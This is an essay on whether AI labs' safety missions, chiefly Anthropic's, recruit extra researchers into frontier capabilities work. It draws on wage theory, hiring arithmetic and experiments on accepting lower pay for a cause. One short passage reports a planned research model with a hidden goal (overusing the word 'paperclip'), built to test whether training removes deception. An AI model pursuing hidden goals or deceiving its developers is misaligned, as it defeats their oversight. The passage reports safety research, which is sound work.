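# Safety missions as a recruiting advantage for frontier AI capabilities work

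## The claim that a safety mission brings in extra researchers

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several have a safety mission, a public statement that they exist to make advanced AI safe, which they present to job applicants as well as governments. Few people have the skills to train such models, and some of those who do think the technology could end in catastrophe. A lab with a safety mission may be able to hire these worried people when other labs cannot, and perhaps for less money. If they then help build more capable models, a mission that the founders adopted for the sake of safety has also enlarged the workforce advancing AI.

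### The labs and their missions

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they say they left because they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. Its only stated goal and product is a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person.

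Most of the argument is about Anthropic, whose mission is also a legal purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public good. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the earliest wording to a 2021 Delaware filing. It said the company would develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, gives the stated good as "the long-term benefit of humanity". Both versions commit the company to developing advanced AI, so someone who joins for the mission is joining a company that intends to build powerful models.

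In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's founders explain why a safety company should work on frontier models. They argue that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. They add that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. They also concede that research with a safety motive could speed up the release of dangerous technology. On this reasoning, a safety lab needs good capabilities researchers, or it falls too far behind the frontier to study it.

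Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Some press reports give about half the latter number. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, for example, cites Fortune's estimate of more than 2,500. The 5,300 figure is more reliable because the company supplied it to a regulator. The lower figure may be out of date. According to the filing, the workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 2,000 staff in September 2025 and, if growth was steady, 2,500 around the turn of the year.

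The total also includes people in sales, law and policy, so it is only an upper limit on the number of researchers whose choice of employer matters here. The supply of researchers who would work at a safety lab but at no other frontier lab must be limited. They could plausibly make up much of a small company but very little of one with thousands of employees, so the motives of those who joined in 2021 may be a poor guide to the motives of those who joined in 2026.

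### The argument in steps

People who talk about the "talent advantage" of a safety mission usually run several claims together. Taken apart, they are these:

1. Some able researchers would refuse to work at other frontier labs.
2. A lab with a safety mission can hire them.
3. The lab pays them less than rivals would.
4. Some of them do capabilities work, meaning research and engineering that makes AI models more able.
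5. The frontier therefore has more capabilities talent than it would have had without the lab.

A safety mission can let a lab pay less even if none of its researchers would refuse to work elsewhere. Suppose a researcher has offers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, likes Anthropic's aims a little better, and accepts a smaller package there. Anthropic saves money, but she is a displaced hire, because she would otherwise have done capabilities work at Google DeepMind. Her choice adds nobody to the field unless Google DeepMind fills the empty post with a newcomer.

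A researcher who would turn down OpenAI at any salary may still get full market pay at Anthropic, because a company that sets pay by job level can't easily tell which applicants would have settled for less. He is an entrant, a hire who would otherwise have done no capabilities work at any frontier lab, so he adds to the frontier workforce even though Anthropic saves nothing on his pay.

Few refusals are likely to be absolute. A researcher with qualms about a lab may just have a very high reservation wage, which is the lowest pay at which she would accept the job. She might turn the lab down at $500,000 a year but accept at $5 million. So researchers who "would refuse other labs" would refuse them at the pay those labs are prepared to offer, and the number of such researchers falls whenever rivals raise their bids.

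A researcher who would truly refuse to work at a lab without a safety mission may still spend all her time at the safety lab looking for flaws in models, which adds nothing directly to capabilities work. The mission therefore adds a capabilities researcher only if the same person would refuse to work at a lab without one, is hired by the safety lab and is assigned to capabilities work. She does not also have to accept lower pay, which matters separately because it leaves the lab more money for other things.

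A lab with a safety mission could also bring in extra researchers for reasons unrelated to that mission. Any new, well-funded lab creates posts, hires experienced people away from its rivals, and leaves those rivals to train replacements. It may also recruit from outside the field. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff had no prior experience of machine learning. Many of these people could well be new to the field, but they might have entered it because Anthropic was willing to hire people without the usual background, and a lab with no safety mission could copy that policy.

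Several labs have safety missions, which further complicates the claim. If a researcher would never work for Meta but would have been content at OpenAI or Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic did not bring them into the field. As more labs adopt a safety mission, each can claim fewer entrants, although the missions together might still account for many.

### Capabilities work and safety work

Safety work tries to make AI models behave as their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic divides research into three categories rather than just safety and capabilities. It defines capabilities research as work that makes models better at any sort of task, for instance by making them more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks whether models really have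 those qualities, and whether the methods will still work on stronger models.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, an advertisement for a post in London, describes a capabilities job. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of it. The sample projects include speeding up attention mechanisms (the parts of a model that relate each word to the others), comparing the computing costs of different model designs, and spreading one training run over thousands of processors. Any frontier lab would want this work done. Yet the advertisement opens with the company's mission, lists care about the societal impact of one's work among the qualifications, and says a well-suited candidate has ambitious goals for AI safety. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, for a job on the team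 that trains the company's commercial models, also ties the work to building safe and beneficial AI. Anthropic therefore tries to bring mission-minded people into capabilities work as well as safety work, though the advertisements don't show how often it succeeds.

On the safety side, Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to run the training of reward models, which are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. The company presents the job as combining engineering and alignment research to make Claude, its AI model, more helpful, harmless and honest. Under Anthropic's own scheme, this work belongs to the middle category, alignment capabilities.

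Vox's 2023 report from Anthropic's offices gives an example closer to pure safety research. The research scientist Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude with a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. The model was meant to test whether the company's methods fail, and nobody would want it as a product.

The line between safety and capabilities work is least clear for RLHF. A model that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers is safer to release but also much easier to sell, so people who work on AI safety have long argued about whether RLHF was safety research. Anthropic maintains that it was, because its later safety methods built on RLHF, more honest models can help with alignment research, and evidence that alignment makes models more valuable may persuade other developers to spend money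 on it. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that RLHF left capabilities unchanged, and Anthropic openly calls such techniques economically valuable.

Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, raises the same difficulty because Anthropic describes it as both safety work and a cause of faster progress. In one statement, the company classes the method under alignment capabilities and also cites its reduced need for human feedback as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research.

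The boundaries between jobs are also unclear. Anthropic (2026) has advertised a single engineering job, on the training that follows pre-training, to improve its models' "capabilities, alignment, and safety". The sample projects for the London pre-training job include visualizing what happens inside a model, which resembles safety research. According to the careers page, engineers do a lot of research and researchers do a lot of engineering. A count of the capabilities staff at a safety lab could change a good deal depending on how it classifies these jobs. If improving reward models counts as capabilities work, then many people who joined to work on safety are also doing capabilities work, but if it does not, the number of mission-driven people in capabilities jobs may be modest.

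### Who makes the claim

Anthropic's leaders proudly claim that its safety mission brings in extra researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta was offering very large pay packages to researchers at rival labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match them. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, he said that some of his staff would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He said Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission.

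A person who turns down Meta's money to stay at Anthropic has shown that she values something about Anthropic more than the difference in pay, but not that she would leave frontier work if Anthropic vanished. She might well go to OpenAI. What she values may not be the mission, either. Anthropic told Mint that people choose it for its commitment to safety, the quality of its research and the strength of its team, and a lab with no safety mission could offer the last two.

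Anthropic still builds its mission into hiring. Its careers page lists "Put the mission first" among the company's principles and tells applicants that the mission is the final arbiter in its decisions. According to an Axios report cited by Free Press Journal, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. The question may select for people who care about safety, or for people who can guess the right answer. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, describes the company as "deeply values-driven", and the same prospectus lists a failure to keep key staff among the risks to investors. Amodei has reportedly worried that the sums now on offer will make it harder to retain employees who are genuinely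 committed to the mission (Fortune, 2026).

Critics, many of them from the AI safety circles where Anthropic has recruited, largely agree that its safety mission brings in extra researchers, but they consider this harmful. They argue that the company's reputation has drawn conscientious engineers into an AI race they would otherwise have stayed out of. Defenders reply that frontier AI development would be more dangerous without such people.

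Lab executives and their critics agree that a safety mission brings in extra researchers, but their agreement is weak evidence because neither side has had much reason to check. The belief that his staff won't leave for more money helps a chief executive recruit and resist a bidding war. The critics' charge that the lab did harm relies on the same belief, since a lab that only moved researchers between existing companies would have done far less damage.

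### What evidence there is

Economic theory predicts when workers will accept less pay for a job they approve of, and when this increases the number of workers rather than moving them between jobs. Experiments and surveys have measured how much pay people give up for a cause. Founders, recruiters and staff have described their own decisions, though they often have something to gain from how they describe them. OpenAI recruited on a similar appeal in its early years, so its history is an earlier test of the idea. Salary records allow comparisons between labs, but a gap in pay can reflect seniority or the expected value of shares. Career records show where people came from and how long they stayed.

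Career records can show, for example, that a researcher left Google for Anthropic in 2024, but not whether she would have stayed at Google, moved to OpenAI, or left to teach if Anthropic had not existed. To find that out directly, a lab would have to turn away at random some of the people it wanted to hire, and someone would have to follow their careers. Nobody has done this, so every estimate of how many researchers a safety mission has brought to frontier AI work, including the researchers' own, depends on a guess about what they would have done otherwise.

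## What the economics of pay and hiring predicts

Economists have models of why people accept less pay for work they approve of, and of what happens to the rest of an industry when one employer hires away its workers. These models show which facts about pay and hiring are relevant to whether a safety mission adds researchers to the field. Willingness to take less pay matters less than people tend to assume.

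### Why an attractive job can pay less

Adam Smith attributed the good wages of public hangmen to the unpleasantness of their work. *The theory of equalizing differences* (Rosen, 1987) formalises this idea by treating a worker as selling her labour and buying the features of her job in the same transaction. The pay she gives up for features she likes, or the extra pay she receives for features she dislikes, is the compensating differential.

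*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, describes the simplest case, which has two kinds of job, one in clean air and one in dirty air. The workers are equally productive but differ in how much they mind the dirt, and so in how much extra pay they would want to take the dirty job. Each worker takes it if it pays at least that much more than the clean job. The pay gap settles at the level that fills both kinds of job.

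Suppose the clean job is a post at a lab with a safety mission, the dirty one is a post at an ordinary frontier lab, and each lab has five posts to fill from the same ten equally able researchers. The least concerned researcher would work at the ordinary lab for no extra pay, the next would want an extra $20,000 a year, the next $40,000, and so on up to $180,000. To fill its posts, the ordinary lab must pay about $90,000 a year more than the safety lab. The five researchers who want $80,000 or less then go to the ordinary lab, and the five who want $100,000 or more go to the safety lab.

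Those five would have given up $140,000 on average, so the $90,000 gap understates how much they care. Economists call the other $50,000 a rent, the amount by which a worker's deal beats the least she would accept. As Williams stresses, the market gap shows only the preference of the marginal worker, who is nearly indifferent between the two jobs.

The pay gap also depends on how many people the safety lab wants to hire. If it has seven posts and the ordinary lab has three, it must hire someone who would move to the ordinary lab for only $60,000 more, and the gap falls to about $50,000. If it wants all ten researchers, it gets no discount. A mission should therefore save a lab much more per employee when it has fifty employees than when it has five thousand, unless concern about AI spreads among researchers as fast as the lab grows.

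All this assumes that researchers differ about which employers are attractive, as workers in general probably do. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but not on which they would prefer to work for.

Compensating differentials are hard to find in pay records. Charles Brown reviewed the early studies in 1980 and found mixed support for the theory. The usual explanation was that the studies had not accounted for differences in ability. More able people can earn more and may give up some of that pay for better conditions, so pleasant jobs attract people who would earn more anywhere. Comparisons of Anthropic's pay with its rivals' have the same problem. If Anthropic hires stronger researchers, its pay could match its rivals' even though everyone there took a cut, and if it hires less experienced ones, its pay could be lower even though nobody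 did.

### Motivated workers and smaller bonuses

Rosen's theory is about which job a person takes, while *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how an employer gets people to work hard once they are hired. In the model, the employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus when a project succeeds. Some workers also get satisfaction from success if they share the employer's mission. The bonus and the satisfaction both encourage effort, so the employer can offer these workers a smaller bonus.

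Suppose a successful project is worth $800,000 to a lab, and a researcher's effort sets the chance of success. Each additional bit of effort is more tiring than the last, so she raises that chance by one percentage point for every $10,000 she stands to gain from success. If she cares only about money, a $400,000 bonus for success leads her to succeed 40% of the time. This is the most profitable bonus for the lab, because a larger one would raise the odds but leave the lab too little of the $800,000. The lab makes an average of $160,000 per project.

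Another researcher gets satisfaction worth $200,000 from success, on top of any bonus. The most profitable bonus for the lab to offer her is $300,000. Success is then worth $500,000 to her, so she succeeds half the time, and the lab makes an average profit of $250,000. The lab pays her less per success than it pays the first researcher, and she succeeds more often.

This only works if the missions match. At a lab whose aims she doesn't care about, the same researcher needs the full $400,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If her own lab drops its mission and keeps paying $300,000, her success rate falls to 30%. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. One reason may be that researchers hired for one mission succeed less often when the lab changes it.

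The model predicts smaller bonuses tied to results, but total pay need not fall. If rivals bid for a motivated researcher, her lab may have to match much of what they offer in some form. The model also takes the set of workers as fixed and sorts them among employers, so it leaves out people entering the field. Its predictions could therefore all hold even if every researcher at a safety lab would otherwise have worked at Google DeepMind. Economists have since tested parts of these predictions in field experiments.

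### Cheap talent and extra talent

Two hypothetical researchers show why a pay cut proves little. Ana has an offer of $1 million a year from an ordinary frontier lab. Working for a safety mission is worth $150,000 a year to her, so she would take anything above $850,000 at a safety lab. Tom earns $300,000 teaching at a university. He would leave for the safety lab at $400,000, but he thinks the other frontier labs are reckless and would want $3 million to join one, so he would turn down their $1 million offer.

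The safety lab pays both of them $900,000. Ana took a 10% cut for the mission, and a reporter could fairly say she turned down more money on principle, but she is a displaced hire because she would otherwise have gone to the rival. Tom tripled his salary and is an entrant. If the lab raised both salaries to the market rate of $1 million, it would no longer save money on either of them, and Tom would be just as much of an addition.

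Tom is an entrant because the ordinary labs offer him less than the minimum he would accept to work there, whatever the safety lab pays him. Someone who takes a pay cut to join the safety lab must like it enough to make up for the lost pay, and people who like it a great deal are probably more likely to dislike its rivals, so a pay cut is some evidence that a person is an entrant. But a researcher might love the safety lab, accept $400,000 to work there, and still consider its rivals decent second choices.

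The size of the pay cut also matters. A researcher who turns down a rival's $1 million for a $300,000 university post must prefer teaching to the rival's work by more than $700,000 a year. Ana's $100,000 sacrifice is much smaller.

### Bargaining with only one acceptable employer

Tom has little bargaining power because he would work at only one frontier lab. Suppose each researcher is worth $1.1 million to the safety lab, and negotiation sets pay halfway between that figure and the least the researcher would accept. Ana, who would accept $850,000, gets $975,000. Tom, who would accept $400,000, gets $750,000. Although they are equally good at the job, Tom earns $225,000 less because he cares more about safety.

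Evidence from ordinary labour markets suggests that alternatives do affect pay in this way. In *Outside Options in the Labour Market*, Caldwell and Danieli (2024) used German data to build an index of workers' other job opportunities, which depend on their skills, commuting costs and preferences. They estimated that differences in these opportunities explain 20% of the earnings gap between men and women. The effect on a worker also depends on how firms set pay. In *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) point out that individual bargaining favours people with good alternatives, while fixed pay favours people who get jobs at high-paying firms.

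If each lab negotiated pay individually and knew its applicants' feelings, its entrants would be among its lowest-paid staff, and unusually low pay would be a fair sign of an extra researcher. But Tom has good reason to hide his feelings, and he can show the safety lab a written offer of $1 million from a company he would never join. A lab that asks applicants how much they care about its mission is collecting, perhaps unintentionally, the information it would need to tell that he wouldn't take the other offer.

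Anthropic says it doesn't bargain this way. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company assigns each candidate a level and refuses to negotiate it, because it considers negotiation unfair. On a uniform scale, Tom earns the same as Ana, so a lab that wants to hire people like her has to pay them both at least $850,000, which leaves Tom a rent of at least $450,000. The scale keeps the lab from paying the most committed applicants less because of their commitment, unless it assigns them a lower level to begin with. Salaries on such a scale also don't show who would have refused to work elsewhere.

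Other employers also seem to pay workers more than it would take to keep them. In *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market*, Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2021) assume that an employer can't see any one worker's tastes, so to grow it must raise pay for everyone of the same type. Fitting their model to US tax records for 2001 to 2015, they estimate that workers would on average give up 13% of their wages to stay in their current jobs.

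*Bidding for Talent* (Roussille and Scuderi, 2026) tests whether firms offer less to workers who especially want to work for them. It uses data from Hired.com, a site where technology firms send candidates interview requests with a salary attached, which show every bid a candidate received and which ones she accepted. The value candidates placed on the same firm varied, with a standard deviation of about 14% of the salary they asked for. Firms could have predicted some of this variation and cut their offers to the people most likely to want them by 3 percentage points more than their offers to the people who valued them least. Models in which firms didn't do this fit the data better. Firms still paid workers about 19.5% less than they were worth to the firm, but this markdown was almost uniform across workers.

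The average candidate on the site expected $139,000 a year, so the result may not apply to pay packages in the millions, which companies are more likely to negotiate individually. But for staff on a fixed pay scale, it fits Anthropic's account of itself and suggests that most of the saving from a mission comes from setting the whole scale a little lower.

A uniform scale is also vulnerable to a rival that targets individual employees. If another lab offers Ana $1.2 million, she will stay only for $1.05 million or more, so the safety lab must either lose her or raise pay for everyone at her level, including Tom, who would stay without a raise.

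### Counting the extra researchers

The net addition is the number of people doing frontier capabilities work because a lab exists. Suppose a lab makes H capabilities hires, and a share e of them are entrants. Each entrant adds one person to the field. Each of the others is a displaced hire, who leaves or turns down a rival and so opens a post there. Rivals fill a share r of these posts, the refill rate, with people new to frontier capabilities work. If a rival fills the post by poaching from a third lab, the vacancy simply moves on, and r counts how often a newcomer eventually fills it. So:

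net addition = H × (e + (1 − e) × r)

An ordinary lab with no safety mission would also attract some entrants, since any well-funded new company does. Call their share e0. If it made the same number of hires, its net addition would be H × (e0 + (1 − e0) × r). Subtracting this from the safety lab's figure leaves the part due to the mission:

mission's part = H × (e − e0) × (1 − r)

The (1 − r) is there because the mission replaces some displaced hires with entrants. A displaced hire adds r of a person on average, through the newcomer who may take her old post, so hiring an entrant instead adds only 1 − r.

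In an invented example, a safety lab and an ordinary lab each make 1,000 hires, with e = 0.20, e0 = 0.05 and r = 0.5. The safety lab has 200 entrants and 800 displaced hires, whose departures bring in 400 newcomers, so it adds a net 600 people to the field. The ordinary lab has 50 entrants and 950 displaced hires, whose departures bring in 475 newcomers, so it adds 525. The mission therefore accounts for 75 of the 600 people, equal to 7.5% of the safety lab's hires. An ordinary lab of the same size would have added the other 525.

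### How often rivals refill their posts

Nobody has measured the refill rate for frontier labs. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have argued for years about the closely related question of "replaceability", which is how much difference a person makes by taking a job that someone else would have done anyway.

A post by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, uses supply and demand to estimate how many jobs an industry gains when one more person joins it. The answer is between zero and one, because the newcomer lowers pay slightly, so firms create some jobs and some other workers leave. If workers and firms respond equally to pay, the industry gains half a job.

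The same reasoning works in reverse when a rival loses a researcher. Rivals bid pay up slightly, which attracts some newcomers and leads some firms to give up on filling the post. Suppose a 1% rise in pay increases the number of people willing to do the work by s% and cuts the number of posts by d%. Rivals then refill s / (s + d) of the posts they lose, or two in three if s is 2 and d is 1. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the remaining share, d / (s + d), to argue that people who take jobs in harmful industries can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the work.

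The refill rate is close to one in an industry with a fixed number of posts and a queue of qualified applicants, as in some licensed professions, because someone from the queue takes every vacancy. At the other extreme is what Kuhn calls threshold hiring, where a firm hires everyone who is good enough. The refill rate is then close to zero, because no replacement is waiting when someone leaves. Kuhn's example is Jane Street, a trading firm that he says expands as fast as it can find people.

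Frontier labs compete fiercely for a small number of people, which suggests threshold hiring, but Paul Christiano, replying to Kuhn, doubted that thresholds stay fixed. A firm sets its standard partly by how crowded its field is, so when people leave, the standard falls and newcomers get in. Anthropic's many recruits from outside machine learning also suggest that labs can find and train newcomers when they want to. If computing power limits how many researchers a lab can use, the lab has something closer to a fixed number of posts and will refill any that open up.

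The refill rate probably varies with seniority. A rival that loses one of the few people who have designed a very large training run may not replace her for years, while it could replace a good software engineer within months. The rate also rises over time, as higher pay leads more students to train for the work. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that one more worker creates 0.2 to 0.8 jobs in ordinary labour markets, which implies a refill rate in the same range. But his organisation's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) called the importance of replaceability highly uncertain and said it varied from one situation to another.

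The table uses that range, with 1,000 hires and e0 = 0.05 throughout. Each cell gives the net addition, followed by the part due to the mission.

| Entrant share (e) | Refill rate 0.2 | Refill rate 0.5 | Refill rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 280, of which 40 | 550, of which 25 | 820, of which 10 |
| 0.20 | 360, of which 120 | 600, of which 75 | 840, of which 30 |
| 0.40 | 520, of which 280 | 700, of which 175 | 880, of which 70 |

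A higher refill rate raises the net addition but shrinks the mission's share of it, which weakens the case for blaming a safety lab's mission for enlarging the field. If rivals easily replace the people they lose, the lab has added hundreds of researchers, but an ordinary lab would have added nearly as many. If rivals can't replace them, the mission accounts for much more of the addition, but the addition is small because the lab has mostly hired researchers away from rivals.

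### If the mission changes the number or quality of hires

The formula compares the safety lab with an ordinary lab of the same size. That may be the wrong comparison for Anthropic, whose founders say they left OpenAI to put safety first. If they would otherwise have stayed, and investors wouldn't have backed another new lab instead, the mission is responsible for the whole net addition, which is 600 in the example. If investors would have put the same money into another lab, the figure is closer to 75. Much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic enlarged the field is about which of these would have happened.

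A mission could also let a lab hire more people than an ordinary lab with the same budget. Suppose the safety lab pays $900,000 where an ordinary lab pays $1 million. The payroll for 1,000 people at the ordinary lab would then cover 1,111 at the safety lab. The safety lab's net addition would rise from 600 to 667, and the part due to the mission from 75 to 142. Even if its share of entrants were no higher than the ordinary lab's, it would add 58 more people than the ordinary lab. These gains depend on the lab spending the savings on more researchers and having enough computing power to keep them busy.

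The other large assumption is that all researchers are equally able. The people who refill rivals' posts are likely to be less experienced than those who left. If each newcomer is worth 0.7 of an established researcher, the safety lab's net addition in the main example falls from 600 to the equivalent of 480, while the mission's part rises from 75 to about 98. The mission's part rises because weaker replacements at rival labs widen the gap between what an entrant adds and what a hire from a rival adds.

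A mission could also raise or lower the quality of the people it attracts. Some of the best researchers may be among the most worried about AI, and they can be choosy about where they work. But a lab that pays below the market will also appeal to people who could not earn as much elsewhere, and commitment to the mission is easy to fake.

A mission could also speed up capabilities work by making researchers more productive, even if it brought no one new into the field. In the bonus example, the researcher succeeded 50% of the time at a lab whose aims she shared and 40% of the time at a lab whose aims meant nothing to her. If half of the 800 displaced hires were likewise 25% more productive at the safety lab than they would have been elsewhere, the gain would equal the output of 100 more researchers, which is more than the 75 that the mission adds by bringing in new people.

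## Experiments and surveys on giving up pay for a cause

The best evidence on whether people accept less pay for work they approve of comes from biologists, online freelancers and public servants in Mexico and Zambia. In some studies, economists compared the job offers people received. In others, they randomly varied a job's pay and description and recorded who applied and for how much. The evidence on AI researchers comes mostly from surveys.

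### Scientists with several job offers

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied job offers rather than asking scientists how much pay they would give up for the freedom to publish, which they may overstate. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research post after a PhD and looking for long-term jobs. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, another of her MIT lectures, reports that 66 of them had more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary and how far the employer let researchers behave like academics, including whether they could publish their discoveries, how strongly the employer encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their earlier projects.

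Several offers to one person get around the ability problem that spoiled the early studies of compensating differentials. In Stern's model, as Williams presents it, a scientist's pay is:

wage = γ × [b + (φ × p − a) × S]

Here γ is the scientist's ability, with 1 as the average, and S is 1 if the firm lets her publish and 0 if it does not. An average scientist's work is worth b to a firm that forbids publishing and p more to a firm that allows it. She receives a share φ of that extra value, and a is the value she places on being allowed to publish. A firm that allows publishing therefore pays the same person less only if a is larger than φ × p.

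Suppose b is $100,000, p is $20,000, φ is one half and a is $25,000. An average scientist earns $100,000 at a firm that forbids publishing and $85,000 at one that allows it. A scientist who is 50% more able earns $150,000 or $127,500. She values publishing more, so she is more likely to choose the firm that allows it. If she does, an economist who compared her pay with that of an average scientist at the other firm would conclude that the freedom to publish comes with $27,500 of extra pay, when she has given up $22,500 for it.

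Stern found this reversal in his data. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid more when he compared different people, but less when he compared offers made to the same person. The result held when he left out academic jobs, and the offers people accepted looked much like the ones they rejected.

The same equation would describe a safety lab if S stood for the mission, a for the value a researcher places on it, and p for the extra output it inspires. If the mission makes her more productive and the lab shares the gain with her, her pay could match a rival's even though she cares a great deal about safety. Repeating Stern's study would require a group of researchers who had simultaneous offers from Anthropic and another frontier lab.

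Even that would be weak evidence about entrants. Stern's data cover only job offers, and people seldom go through interviews at firms they would refuse on principle. The data can therefore be used to estimate how much pay someone like Ana, the researcher in the earlier example who slightly preferred the safety lab to its rival, would give up to work there. Someone like Tom, who would work at only one lab, would probably have a single offer, and Stern's method drops such people. Williams also notes that the preference for science may partly reflect career concerns. Publishing builds a reputation, so some of the pay that biologists gave up may have been an investment in later jobs.

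Technology start-ups offer a comparison closer to AI. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, high-ability graduates at start-ups earn roughly 20% less than their peers at established firms. These graduates highly value autonomy and working with the latest technology. So many people want these jobs that start-ups can pick the most talented. Anthropic was a start-up, and its researchers work with some of the most advanced models. Some of its early staff may have taken less pay for those reasons, and would have done the same at a new lab that never mentioned safety.

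### Employers that mention good works

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do tasks that take a few minutes and usually pay less than a dollar. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano posed there as a company looking for people to interpret images. While workers waited to hear whether they were eligible, she showed a randomly chosen majority a message about the company's charitable giving. She then asked everyone which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task.

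Workers had good reason to answer honestly. The company picked a payment at random and gave the task only to people who had said they would accept that amount. Someone willing to work for 10 cents who claimed to want 20 would have lost the task whenever the payment fell in between. If she had claimed to want only 5 cents, she could have ended up working for less than 10.

The 342 workers who saw a message asked for 14.0 cents on average, against 15.8 cents for the 92 who saw none. The gap is about 11%, or 12% in Burbano's regression. If the message had no effect, a gap this large would still occur by chance 5% to 10% of the time, so the result is only marginally significant.

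The message had a much larger effect on workers with perfect approval ratings, meaning that past employers had accepted all their work. These workers asked for about 7 cents more than the others without the message, but only about 1 cent more with it. If the best AI researchers responded like this, a mission would save a lab the most money on its highest-paid researchers. But the finding depends on about 23 people, because Burbano had ratings for only 79 workers who saw no message, and 29% of those ratings were perfect.

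Burbano also asked the workers who had seen a message how they interpreted it. Those who took it as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for nearly 4 cents less than those who did not. Whether the message made them feel good about the employer mattered little. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a charitable message works partly by leading workers to expect fair treatment, which would appeal to selfish workers too. Researchers may likewise take a safety mission as a sign that the managers are honest and considerate. They would then accept somewhat less pay to work there even if they had no objection to the other labs.

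In a second experiment, Burbano worked with a start-up that advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site where freelancers bid for work. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, and the others bid $131, so the message seemed to lower bids by 44%.

The true effect may well have been smaller. Only 79 people bid, and a few very high bids raised the average for the group that saw no message. Leaving out the highest and lowest 2% of bids, and adjusting for the bidders' sex and experience, reduced the gap from $58 to $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers, and Burbano could not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of the message. By chance, 46% of the bidders who saw no message lived in the United States, compared with 26% of those who saw it, but the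 gap was still $49 after she adjusted for location and other characteristics.

It is hard to know what either percentage implies for a job that pays millions. A worker on Mechanical Turk gave up less than 2 cents to support a company she approves of. A researcher who takes $1 million from a safety lab when a rival has offered $5 million gives up $4 million a year. If she cares about safety, she could instead take the larger offer and donate the difference to safety research. But someone who already earns $1 million may have little use for more, so she may be willing to give up a larger share of her pay than a freelancer could afford.

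Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tested a social message on hourly workers. They started a real data-entry company, whose clients included Uber and a research institute at the University of Chicago, and advertised for staff on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They emailed further details to the 1,103 people who replied, with pay randomly set at either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the emails also included four sentences explaining that some clients did charitable work and that the company charged those clients only what the work cost. The table shows the share of people who then applied.

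| Email | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the social message | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| With the social message | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The message raised the share who applied by 8.4 percentage points (about 24%), and the extra $4 an hour raised it by 11 points (about 32%). The message's effect was about three-quarters as large as the raise's, though the abstract calls the two comparable. If each extra dollar has the same effect, the four-sentence message attracted as many applicants as a raise of about $3 an hour would have.

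The company hired 170 of the applicants to record details such as litter and potholes from street photographs over ten days. Those recruited with the social message took about 15% less time per photograph and were slightly more accurate. Hedblom and colleagues also told every worker on alternate days that the day's client was a charity. On those days people took about 24% less time per photograph than they otherwise would have, and spent over 40% less paid time idle between photographs. This fits Besley and Ghatak's model, in which workers who share an employer's aims put in more effort for the same money.

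Effects that large from a few sentences call for some caution. The study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and its figures for speed and accuracy depend on a detailed statistical model of worker behavior. Ten days of data entry is also too short to show whether the enthusiasm lasts. In a separate study with Fatemeh Momeni, List found that advertising an employer's good works led some workers to cheat more.

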